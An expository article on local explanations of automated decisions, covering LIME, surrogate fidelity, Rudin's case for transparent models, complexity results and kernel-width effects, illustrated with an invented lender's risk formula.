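# Local explanations of automated decisions: how they work, how they carry over to different kinds of data, and what they leave unexplained

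## Opaque decision systems and four kinds of explanation

A local explanation explains why an automated system gave one output for one input, such as why a bank's software refused an applicant or why a filter put a message in the spam folder. It does not describe how the system treats other inputs. Research on local explanations belongs to a field called explainable AI, which developed around systems that learn their own rules from data. A person who writes a decision rule by hand can usually state it, but a system fitted by machine learning to a few hundred thousand past cases may predict well even though nobody, including its makers, can follow how it arrives at an answer.

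*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) drew on 30 surveys published since 2022, which together cover over 100 explanation algorithms. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, set out much of the vocabulary that researchers still use to classify these algorithms.

### Black boxes, and an invented lender

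Guidotti and colleagues define a predictor as a function that takes the recorded features of a case and returns an outcome. It is a black box when people cannot understand the reasoning behind the function and the outcome gives no clue to it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons a function can be a black box. It may be too complicated for anyone to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or its owner may keep it secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again.

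Credit scoring is a natural example because the stakes are plain and the method is mostly hidden. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between the big American credit bureaus. That gap can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage, and she cannot find out which bureau scored her wrongly.

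The lender in the examples that follow is invented. Its system records whether an applicant has missed payments on earlier debts, whether she has held her job only a short time, and whether she has no savings. Each factor is 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The system then computes

risk = 0.1 + 0.6 × (missed payments × short job tenure) + 0.2 × (no savings)

and refuses the loan if the risk is above 0.5. Missed payments and short tenure enter only as a product, so neither adds anything to the risk without the other. With three yes-or-no factors there are eight possible applicants:

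| Missed payments | Short job tenure | No savings | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | refuse |

The bottom row shows the applicant whose case recurs throughout. All three factors apply to her, her risk is 0.9, and the system refuses her.

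The lender's one-line formula is simple, and it is opaque only because the lender keeps it secret. Someone trying to explain the refusal can submit applications and see the results, but cannot see the formula. The reader can see it, and so can check whether an explanation is right about the system. Nobody can check an explanation of a real neural network this way.

### Accuracy and fidelity

An outsider can still build a surrogate, a simple, readable model trained to imitate the black box. The surrogate's accuracy is the share of cases in which its output matches the truth (for a lender, whether the borrower repaid). Its fidelity is the share in which its output matches the black box's, whether or not the black box is right.

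Suppose the surrogate for the lender's system is the rule "refuse anyone who has missed payments". It matches the system in six of the eight rows and fails in the two where an applicant with missed payments has been in her job for a long time. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, its fidelity is 75%. Its accuracy can't be determined from the table, which has no column for who would have repaid the loan.

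Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measured both accuracy and fidelity (how often the explanation agrees with the model) in the mid-1990s. Their program, Trepan, trains a small decision tree on the answers of a neural network. On a heart-disease data set, the network was right on about 84.5% of test cases and the tree on about 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. On a set of DNA sequences, where the task was to recognise stretches called promoters, the network was right on 90.6% of cases and the tree on 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7%. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. The figures therefore imply that the tree corrected an error of the network in about 6% of cases and made a new one in about 9%. The corrections help someone who wants to find promoters, but for someone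 who wants to know how the network behaves, they are errors too.

Fidelity has a limit of its own, which is that it counts only outputs. Two models can agree on nearly every output while relying on different inputs. Rudin illustrates this with the best-known dispute about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, Rudin objects, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce the scores of a system that has no access to it. She does not claim to know that COMPAS is such a system, only that the surrogate could not show otherwise. (ProPublica also reported that COMPAS rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk twice as often as white ones. That finding compares scores with what happened later and needs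 no surrogate, so the objection leaves it standing.)

### Four problems

People who talk about opening a black box may want quite different things. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish four problems, and the lender can illustrate each one.

A regulator checking that the lender obeys the law needs to know how the system behaves over all applicants. This is model explanation, and it is usually done by building a surrogate that imitates the black box everywhere. The method takes the black box *b* and a data set *D* and returns a comprehensible global predictor, from which a person can read off the logic. Trepan, an early example, explains a neural network by generating cases, having the network classify them, and growing a decision tree from the results. At each step it expands the part of the tree where fidelity to the network could improve most, which it estimates by multiplying the share of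 cases that reach that part by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples to use as the tree gets deeper, but Trepan can always generate more, and in the experiments it considered at least 1,000 before choosing each split. For the lender, this would mean submitting many made-up applications and growing a tree from the approvals and refusals.

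Such a tree is less useful to the refused applicant, who wants to know why the system gave her 0.9. She needs an outcome explanation, an account of why the system gave a particular output for a particular input. It can be useful to her even if it would be wrong for another applicant.

In the inspection problem, the method returns a visual or textual representation of how the black box works or why some outputs are more likely than others. One common tool is the partial dependence plot, which charts the output against one or two features. An analyst at the lender could use it to chart risk against job tenure. Unlike a surrogate, the plot cannot stand in for the black box and classify new applicants.

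Finally, the lender could do without the black box. In transparent design, it uses records of past loans to train a predictor that people can read, and lets that predictor make the decisions. The formal statement of this problem contains the data set *D* but no black box *b*. Fidelity does not apply because there is no black box to imitate, but the lender still has to measure how much accuracy it loses, if any.

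Lending offers some evidence on that question. In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), the company behind the main American consumer credit score, challenged researchers to predict who would repay a home-equity credit line and to explain the predictions. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, describe IBM's entry, which consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind, and took first place in an empirical evaluation. In that evaluation, data scientists saw the explanations without the predictions and had to work out what the model would predict. Their success counted for 70% of the score and their speed for the rest. The prize therefore rewarded a model whose predictions people could work out themselves, which is useful but not the same as being a good credit model. *A Holistic Approach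 to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) objects that the model of Dash and colleagues, whose algorithm produced the two rules, is unlikely to rank applicants well by risk. Its own transparent model, a sum of readable sub-scores, has an AUC of around 0.80. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer, so guessing would score 0.5.) An earlier paper on the same model, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), notes that each of the 23 features in the FICO data is itself understandable. It also suggests that a lender may want an opaque model for a reason unrelated to accuracy, which is to keep a "secret sauce".

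Rudin generalizes this point, recommending that people design transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that when the data are structured and the features meaningful, complicated models seldom do much better than simple ones. Craven and Shavlik's results on the heart data give her claim some support. The tree that Trepan extracted from the network reached 81.8% accuracy, close to the network's 84.5%. A standard tree-learning program reached only 71.0%, so it had missed a small and fairly accurate tree. This is one data set of 303 patients, but it suggests that the accuracy of readable models depends a good deal on the method used to find them.

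Rudin's other argument is that an imperfect surrogate undermines trust in its explanations. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong about the black box one time in ten, and a person who cannot tell whether her own explanation is among the wrong ones has no reason to rely on it. The problem is less serious for outputs, because anyone who can query the black box can check whether the surrogate agrees with it on the case in hand. But the check cannot show whether the two agree for the same reasons, and the COMPAS example still supports Rudin on that point. In any case, the lender chooses between a transparent model and an explained one, and the applicant has to deal with whatever system refused her.

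### Which models people can read

Surrogates and transparent designs both assume that some models are readable. According to Guidotti and colleagues, the literature recognises only decision trees, rules and linear models as readable. A decision tree runs a case through a series of tests, where each answer determines the next test, until the case reaches a leaf that gives the decision. A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this outcome". A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so the sign and size of each contribution show the reader whether that feature raised or lowered the total and by how much.

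Every case ends in exactly one leaf of a decision tree, whereas two rules in a set may apply to the same applicant and give opposite decisions. Putting the rules in order and applying only the first that matches removes the conflict, but then readers must read the earlier rules to understand a later one.

Any of these models becomes unreadable if it is large enough. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no one can understand a linear model in which hundreds of features carry weight, even though every weight is visible. Researchers therefore ask for short rules, small trees and sparse linear models (those in which most weights are zero). They measure complexity by the number of conditions in a rule, the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights. These measures only roughly indicate how easy a model is to understand. Domain experts may prefer a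 larger model to a smaller one, and someone facing an emergency can take in less than a loan officer with plenty of time. Guidotti and colleagues found no real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

### Model-agnostic and model-specific methods

Explanation methods also differ in the access they require. A model-agnostic method needs only to submit inputs to the black box and record the outputs. These inputs are often perturbations, which are altered copies of the input under study. A model-specific method uses the internals of one type of model, such as the distances between the trees in a forest of decision trees, so it works only on that type.

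The purpose a method was designed for doesn't determine whether it is model-agnostic. Craven and Shavlik built Trepan for neural networks, but it would work as well on any other classifier because it only queries the network. The method in *ReasonX* (2026) reasons only about decision trees, yet it counts as agnostic if the tree is a sufficiently faithful surrogate for a black box. Such labels overlap, and according to *GFGE* (2026), hybrid methods can have several at once.

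*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) made an early practical case for model-agnostic methods. If an explanation method works for only one type of model, an organisation that switches to a better model of another type must also change its explanations, and doctors or loan officers must learn to read the new kind. A model-agnostic method avoids this and also lets users compare how two different models treat the same person.

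*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that an explanation produced after the fact is an output of the explanation method, not of the model, and may not reflect the model's internal reasoning. Not everyone can query the model, either. The lender's staff can submit as many invented applications as they like, but a refused applicant usually has one letter and no way to try again with different facts. Guidotti and colleagues mention the case in which only a fixed set of past decisions is available, but leave it aside because too little had been written about it.

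### How local explanation began

The idea of explaining single outputs predates the present methods. Builders of expert systems, the rule-based and probabilistic programs of the 1980s, already wanted to show which pieces of evidence had led to a conclusion. For classifiers that learn from data, most researchers before about 2008 asked only which features mattered over the whole data set. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, showed what this can miss. They explained a case by the gradient of the predicted probability at that point, a list of numbers giving how fast the prediction would rise or fall if each feature increased slightly. They trained a classifier to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations. Compounds that contain an epoxide group generally do, and the gradients reflected this, except among steroids, where the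 group made almost no difference. Chemists had known of the exception since 1983, but an average over all compounds would have hidden it. At about the same time, Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided a prediction into contributions from the individual feature values, using only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Both groups distinguished explaining a prediction from judging whether it was correct. When Štrumbelj and Kononenko let a neural network fit pure noise, their method showed what the network had "learned", even though it was useless, and they held that this is the purpose of an explanation. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, combined these ideas with the older idea of a surrogate. It fits a small readable model to the black box's answers on perturbations of one input, giving more weight to the perturbations closest to that input.

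## The argument for explaining one decision at a time

The refused applicant needs an outcome explanation, which Guidotti and colleagues define formally. The definition involves the black box *b*, a data set *D* and the record *x* whose outcome she wants to understand:

f(b, D) = cₗ

εₗ(b, cₗ, x) = e

The function *f* takes the black box *b* and the data and returns cₗ, a comprehensible local predictor that imitates *b*. The function εₗ takes *b*, cₗ and the record *x*, and returns *e*, an explanation of *x* that a person can understand. If cₗ is a small decision tree, *e* might be the path that *x* follows through it.

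The definition does not specify where cₗ has to imitate *b*. As written, *f* does not take *x* as an input, so it would return the same local predictor for every applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, makes the predictor depend on the record *x*. It searches a class of readable models for the one with the lowest sum of two penalties, one for departing from the black box near *x* and one for complexity.

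For the invented lender, an outsider could submit the refused applicant's form and then three more, each with one answer changed. Removing the missed payments lowers her risk from 0.9 to 0.3. A longer job tenure does the same, and savings lower it to 0.7. One linear formula reproduces all four results:

risk ≈ −0.5 + 0.6 × (missed payments) + 0.6 × (short job tenure) + 0.2 × (no savings)

Here the formula is cₗ, and the explanation *e* is its three weights. The argument that this is enough has four premises:

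1. The applicant asks why her case had this outcome.
2. The answer lies in how the outcome depends on her features, at her case and near it.
3. Near one case, a simple model can often match a complex one.
4. People can read a simple model.

If all four claims hold, a simple model that is faithful near the case is enough to explain the decision. The claim about what the applicant asks is hard to dispute, although a regulator would ask something else. The other three each face a serious objection.

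### Reasons and like cases

A reason normally covers more than one case. A teacher who fails an essay because it was late must fail the other late essays too, or give a further reason. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* likewise notes that a lender may refuse one applicant for having too many open accounts while its model offers a loan to someone with just as many. If the invented lender's letter cites only missed payments, the applicant can point to two rows of the table in which people with missed payments got loans.

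*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) turns this into a requirement called sufficiency. If the presence of a zebra explains why a classifier labelled one photograph "savannah", the classifier should give that label to every photograph with a zebra in it, even those given a different explanation. Sufficiency comes in degrees, since the classifier may do this for most zebra photographs but not all.

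The best reply is to add conditions until the reason holds generally. The invented lender refuses everyone with both missed payments and a short job tenure, so a letter that cites both gives a reason that applies to every such applicant. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* finds such rules in the FICO data by elimination. Each condition that is true of the applicant rules out some of the past cases with the opposite prediction, and the program looks for a small set of conditions that together rule out all of them. For one person the model rated high risk, the program returned an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving debt burden above 73. The model had made the same prediction for all 700 people in the data who met both conditions.

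A rule that fits all past cases may still fail for a new one. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) found that rules from a set-cover method that produces such rules, and from a better-known method, Anchor, often fail for some input that meets their conditions. A rule that lists every feature of the case at its exact value never fails, but it applies only to identical cases, so it is useless as a reason.

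So although the applicant asks about one case, a good answer covers a class of cases, and "near" has to mean "alike in the respects that the reason mentions". The second premise needs amending but still holds, because a rule for that class leaves out most of the model. The objection doesn't apply to weights, because a weight of 0.6 for missed payments only describes how this applicant's risk would change without them. It doesn't imply that missed payments are enough for a refusal.

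### Smooth models and stepped ones

In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) call it a postulate that a black box becomes simpler the more closely one looks at a single case. Taylor's theorem supports this idea for smooth functions. Near a point, such a function equals its value there, plus its slope times the distance moved, plus a remainder that shrinks with the square of the distance. For example, the curve z² touches the straight line 2z − 1 at z = 1. At z = 1.1 the curve has risen by 0.21 and the line by 0.20, so the line misses about 5% of the rise. At z = 1.01 it misses about 0.5%.

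*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) informally states a lower bound on this error. Within a small radius *r* of a point where the function curves, even the best linear surrogate has an error of at least c·r²·‖H‖, where c is a positive constant and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The paper treats this as a weakness of linear surrogates because the error never reaches zero. But if the slope is not zero, shrinking *r* makes the error small compared with the change that the surrogate describes, which is enough for the argument for explaining one decision at a time.

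Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, observed the effect on small data sets. They drew 2,000 points at random from a sphere around one case, had a neural network classify them, and fitted a simple linear classifier, the surrogate, to the results. In general, the smaller the sphere, the better the fit. On a data set about diabetes, smaller spheres also tended to give surrogates with fewer nonzero weights. But smaller spheres reduce coverage, the size of the region in which the surrogate holds, and Poyiadzi and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of a very small region would be of much use.

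Taylor's theorem does not help with decision trees. A tree gives the same output to every case in a leaf, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between leaves, where the slope is undefined. A random forest combines many trees, so its output is also constant between jumps, but it has more jumps. As Gaudel and colleagues point out, a linear surrogate fitted closely enough to such a model gives every feature a weight of zero, which is correct but does not help explain the decision.

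They also found another cause of zero weights. LIME multiplies the error on each perturbation by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the perturbation's distance from the case and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly this factor falls with distance. For a random forest trained on wine data, LIME returned only zeros when σ was 0.1. LIME draws its perturbations without regard to σ, so when σ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the case itself. A perturbation at distance 1 has a weight of 0.17 at the usual σ of 0.75, but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at 0.1. Their own method draws perturbations at the right distance, which fixes the sampling problem, but it still finds no slope where the function is flat.

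Taylor's theorem doesn't apply to the invented lender either, because its inputs are yes-or-no answers and the smallest possible step is changing a whole answer. The linear formula fits because it has as many adjustable numbers as there are outputs to match. With *n* yes-or-no features, a linear model has *n* + 1 adjustable numbers, and a case together with its *n* one-change neighbours gives *n* + 1 outputs, so the model could match them for any black box.

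Even a smooth model can have a gradient near zero for features that matter a great deal. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) notes that a network's gradient can saturate when the network is very confident. Small changes to the input then hardly change the output. This can happen when a system refuses an applicant with near certainty.

For stepped models, Gaudel and colleagues suggest either widening the neighbourhood until it includes some steps or using rules as the surrogate. *FAT Forensics* (2019) illustrates a similar change of surrogate on a standard test set of two interlocking crescents. Near the chosen case, a decision tree followed the black box's boundary better than a straight line did, and it gave the reader conditions instead of weights. Trees approximate smooth slopes badly, which is the opposite weakness to that of linear models. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision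 Trees*, the bound on a tree's error falls as 2^(−d/m), where *d* is the tree's depth and *m* the effective number of dimensions near the case. With one dimension, each extra level halves the bound. With ten dimensions, halving it takes ten extra levels, and a tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves.

So the surrogate has to suit the black box, and someone who can only query the black box doesn't know beforehand which kind of surrogate will. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the black box is highly non-linear even near the case. They reply that anyone can measure the surrogate's fidelity on the perturbations, show the figure to the user, and use it to choose between kinds of surrogate. I think this is the right defence of the third premise, which claims only that a simple model can often match a complex one.

 

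A method can fail to find a good simple model even when one exists. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the first theoretical analysis of LIME, concluded that LIME finds interesting features but may miss important ones, and that its surrogate model is not faithful to the original.

### Many small contributions

To keep LIME's surrogates readable, Ribeiro and colleagues set an infinite complexity penalty on any surrogate with more than K nonzero weights. Gaudel and colleagues report that K is six by default. But some decisions may depend on hundreds of small contributions. Suppose that 200 features each add 0.004 to an applicant's risk and together raise it from 0.1 to 0.9. A list of six features is readable only because it omits the other 194, and it accounts for 0.024 of the rise, or 3%.

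One reply is to group the features. The transparent credit model in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* sorts 23 features into ten sub-scores, such as one for delinquency, so that a reader can start with ten numbers and then look only at the features behind those that matter. To explain a prediction, the program takes the two sub-scores that contribute most and the two largest factors within each. For a person with a predicted risk of 95.2%, two of the four factors were that the average age of her accounts was 48 months or less and that it was 69 months or less. The first entails the second, so only three of the four factors gave her information. Grouping also requires someone who knows the field well enough to choose sensible groups.

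When no grouping makes sense, no surrogate is both faithful and readable, so the argument fails. Readers could at least see this from the measured fidelity, if it is reported.

### Local fidelity, global fidelity and completeness

A surrogate that matches the black box everywhere also matches it near any one case, so global fidelity implies local fidelity, but only when the match is perfect. Otherwise, the surrogate's errors can cluster around one case even when its average fidelity is high. The rule "refuse anyone who has missed payments" agrees with the invented lender for 75% of the eight kinds of applicant. But it is wrong about an applicant with missed payments, a long job tenure and no savings, and about one of the three kinds of applicant who differ from her in a single feature, so its fidelity near her is 50%.

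Local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a feature can matter in some cases and not in others. For an applicant with none of the three risk factors, missed payments alone would not change her risk, and neither would a short job tenure. The formula "0.1 + 0.2 × (no savings)" is therefore exact for her and for every applicant who differs from her in only one factor. But for the two kinds of applicant the lender refuses, the formula gives risks of 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 0.7 and 0.9, so a lender using it would approve both.

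Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the entire model. "Enough" in the argument's conclusion therefore means enough for the question at hand. The refused applicant can correctly predict the effect of any single change from her three weights. If she adds up two of them, she will expect that removing the missed payments and lengthening her job tenure would cut her risk by 1.2, to −0.3. Her risk would actually be 0.3, because the two factors raise it only when both are present, which she cannot learn from the weights. The rule that cites both factors shows this interaction but omits the effect of savings on her risk. Neither explanation shows whether the lender's reasons are good.

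### Whether the local question is easier

Complexity theory only partly supports the intuition that explaining one decision is easier than explaining a whole model. The theory studies how the worst-case time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem counts as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. They believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete and Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete problems, which ask for a count, are harder than those.

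Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied only local questions in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They imagine a journal whose software rejects papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas. She might ask for a sufficient reason, which is a set of features that guarantees rejection whatever the rest of the paper is like, such as more than ten pages in small type. Or she might ask what share of papers with certain features the journal accepts. For the refused loan applicant, changing one answer would have been enough for approval, the smallest sufficient reason is missed payments plus short tenure, and the lender refuses half of the kinds of applicant with missed payments.

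All three questions are intractable for neural networks. Finding the smallest change takes polynomial time for both decision trees and linear models, but each of the other two questions is tractable for only one of them. For a linear model, one can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason by ranking the features by their contribution to this outcome, keeping the top few, and checking whether they suffice, whereas the same search is NP-complete for trees. Counting takes polynomial time for trees but is #P-complete for linear models. These results give some formal support to the common belief that networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but neither trees nor linear models are easier to explain overall.

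Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) added the global versions in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the outcome for every possible input. For a single case, a feature is necessary if every sufficient reason contains it, and redundant if no minimal sufficient reason does. It is globally necessary or globally redundant if the same holds for every input. The table gives the local complexity first, then the global one. Its results for trees cover a slightly broader class, free binary decision diagrams.

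| Task | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Equal: both polynomial | Local cheaper: polynomial, coNP-complete | Equal: both coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Global cheaper: NP-complete, polynomial | Local cheaper: polynomial, coNP-complete | Global cheaper: Σ₂ᵖ-complete, coNP-complete |
| Identify a redundant feature | Global cheaper: coNP-complete, polynomial | Equal: both coNP-complete | Global cheaper: Π₂ᵖ-complete, coNP-complete |
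| Identify a necessary feature | Equal: both polynomial | Equal: both polynomial | Local cheaper: polynomial, coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Equal: both polynomial | Equal: both #P-complete | Equal: both #P-complete |

The local question takes less computation to answer in three of the fifteen comparisons, and the global one takes less in four. Local explanation is easier for linear models because a feature's weight and its value in the case being explained give its exact contribution, whereas a global reason has to hold for every combination of values.

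Global explanation can take less computation than local explanation because a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. A program can start with all the features and discard them one at a time, in any order, whenever the rest still suffice, and it will always end with the same set. For the invented lender, that set is missed payments and job tenure, since savings never change the decision. A single case may have many minimal reasons, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of features. An applicant with no missed payments and a long job tenure has two, because either fact alone guarantees approval. To find the smallest reason, a program may have to search through many candidates.

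However, a global reason such as "missed payments and job tenure" identifies which features matter to the lender's decisions but not how. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, add that a global reason often includes nearly every feature, because it can leave out only those that never make any difference. They therefore require only that the chosen features settle the outcome with a certain probability, averaged over inputs in the global version.

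The relaxed local problem is still hard even for a decision tree, where no polynomial-time method can find a minimal local reason unless P = NP. The global version for a decision tree can be solved in polynomial time. If the probabilities come from a fixed data set, the global version can be solved in polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, but the local version remains intractable for neural networks and ensembles of trees.

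The difference arises because adding a feature to the set can lower the average probability in the local version but never in the global one. Suppose that all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, and take one whom the lender approved despite missed payments. With no features fixed, the probability of approval is 75%, and fixing her missed payments lowers it to 50%. A program that discards features one by one can therefore stop at a set that looks minimal even though a much smaller set would also do.

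These results concern exact answers in the worst case. Barceló and colleagues caution that the comparisons depend on the choice of questions, and that their measure does not capture how well a person understands an explanation. Methods such as LIME avoid the hard problems by sampling. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 perturbations, and one by a large image network in about ten minutes. But sampling does not guarantee that the features in the explanation suffice for the decision, or that no shorter list would.

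## What counts as near, and how closely the simple model must fit

LIME's explanation of a decision depends on which perturbations it treats as near the case and how much weight it gives each one. Users can change both settings, and the defaults are rules of thumb.

### LIME step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues start by listing the interpretable components of the input *x*, the parts of it that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email. The list *x′* has a 1 for each component. The refused applicant's components are her three risk factors, so *x′* is (1, 1, 1). LIME then takes five steps:

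1. It makes *N* perturbations by removing components at random. Each perturbation has a short form *z′*, in which a 0 marks a missing component, and a full form *z* that the black box can read.
2. It submits each *z* to the black box *b* and records the output *b(z)*.
3. It gives each perturbation the weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). This weighting function is the kernel, *D* is a distance, and σ is the kernel's width. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and ordinary straight-line distance for images.
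4. It chooses *K* components with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Under a heavy penalty every weight is zero. As LIME relaxes the penalty, components enter the model one after another, until there are *K* of them.
5. It discards Lasso's weights, which the penalty has shrunk, and fits new ones for the chosen components by weighted least squares.

These steps give an approximate solution to the following problem:

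ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(b, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(b, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (b(z) − g(z′))²

*G* is a class of readable models, here the linear ones, and *g* is any model in that class. The explanation ξ(x) is the *g* that makes the bracket smallest. The local loss *L* takes the squared gap between the black box and the surrogate at each perturbation, multiplies it by the perturbation's weight, and adds up the results. The complexity Ω(g) is the penalty that limits *g* to *K* nonzero weights. An exact solution would compare every set of *K* components, and an email with 100 different words has about 1.2 billion sets of six words. LIME uses Lasso to avoid that search.

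### Three explanations of one refusal

The invented lender's system has only eight possible applicants, so LIME can query each of them once instead of sampling at random. Let D² be the number of answers on which an applicant differs from the refused one. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) gives LIME's default kernel width for tabular data as 0.75 × √d, where *d* is the number of features, or about 1.3 for three features. The table compares the default with a very narrow kernel and with equal weights for all eight applicants. R² is the share of the weighted variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, so 1 is a perfect fit.

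| Kernel | Missed payments | Short job tenure | No savings | Intercept | Her risk (truly 0.9) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.90 | near 1 |
| Default width | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Equal weights | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The weights change because missed payments add 0.6 to the risk of someone with a short tenure and nothing to anyone else's. A linear surrogate can give missed payments only one weight, so it averages the two effects, and the kernel determines the average. The weight is 0.6 × p, where *p* is the share of the total kernel weight that falls on applicants with a short tenure:

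p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

*p* approaches 1 as σ shrinks and one half as σ grows. The weight for savings is 0.2 for every σ, because savings have the same effect on everyone.

So the stated reasons for the same refusal depend on the neighbourhood. Missed payments count three times as much as a lack of savings with the narrow kernel, and one and a half times as much with equal weights. The narrow kernel suits an applicant who wants to know what changing one answer would do. The surrogate with equal weights describes an average over all eight kinds of applicant, and its estimate of risk is off by 0.15 for each of them, including the applicant who was refused.

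Changing the kernel's width can change the signs of the weights as well as their sizes. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on a German credit data set with 1,000 records and 20 features. They explained its predictions on held-out records twice, first with a kernel as wide as the median distance between records and then with one half as wide. A fifth of the weights changed sign. A feature could thus count against an applicant in one explanation and in her favour in the other, although the model and the applicant were the same.

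### How an important feature can vanish

The mathematical analysis in *Explaining the Explainer* shows how a badly chosen width can hide a feature altogether. It studies the version of LIME for tables, which cuts each numerical feature into bins (four by default). The surrogate sees only whether a perturbation falls in the same bin as the case. For a black box that is itself linear, with slope *aⱼ* for feature *j*, the surrogate's average weight for that feature is

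βⱼ = −aⱼ × θⱼ / (αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ))

Here αⱼ is the share of the kernel-weighted perturbations that fall in the case's bin. These perturbations follow a bell curve along each feature, and θⱼ is proportional to the difference in the curve's height between the bin's upper and lower edges.

The formula rightly gives a weight of zero to a feature that the black box ignores, because that feature's slope is zero. But the weight is also zero when θⱼ is zero, however steep the slope. This can happen because βⱼ equals the average output inside the bin minus the average output outside it. If the bin sits symmetrically around the centre of the bell curve, the high values outside the bin offset the low ones and the two averages are equal. The curve's centre lies between the case and the average of the data, and it moves as the width changes, so some widths can put it in the middle of the bin.

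In one experiment, the black box computed 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other features. The explanation should have given x₁ and x₂ weights of equal size and opposite sign, but at a width of 1 the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation while x₁ remained. According to the analysis, readers should not put much trust in the size of the weights. The analysis provides no principled way to choose the width.

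These results assume a linear black box and perturbations drawn from a bell curve, which is about the easiest case for LIME. The analysis also measures distance between the raw inputs, whereas the default software compares the lists of zeros and ones. Garreau and von Luxburg later analysed the default version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) and again found that, for linear functions, LIME gives weights proportional to the true ones and ignores unused features. For models such as decision trees, which divide the inputs into regions and give one output per region, they found artefacts that may mislead the reader.

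### Global features that hide local ones

Laugel and colleagues distinguish global features, which influence predictions everywhere, from local features, which matter only in a small region. In a decision tree, the tests near the root use global features and those just above the leaves use local ones. Laugel and colleagues argue that LIME tends to report the global features even where only the local ones matter.

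In the lender example, the narrow kernel correctly gives the applicant with none of the three risk factors weights of 0, 0 and 0.2. When all samples count equally, every applicant gets the same surrogate, and hers has weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Even at the default width, the weights are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.20. If LIME could list only two factors, it would leave out savings, the only one of the three that could change her risk by itself.

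Laugel and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 1,000 points from the interlocking-crescents test set. A random forest separated the crescents well, with an AUC of 0.93, and its boundary changed direction from place to place. They used LIME to explain three widely scattered points. The three surrogates had boundaries with similar slopes, close to the overall direction of the forest's boundary but in some places far from its local direction. Laugel and colleagues attribute this to LIME's sampling, which they say draws perturbations from across the whole data set and relies on the kernel to give less weight to the distant ones.

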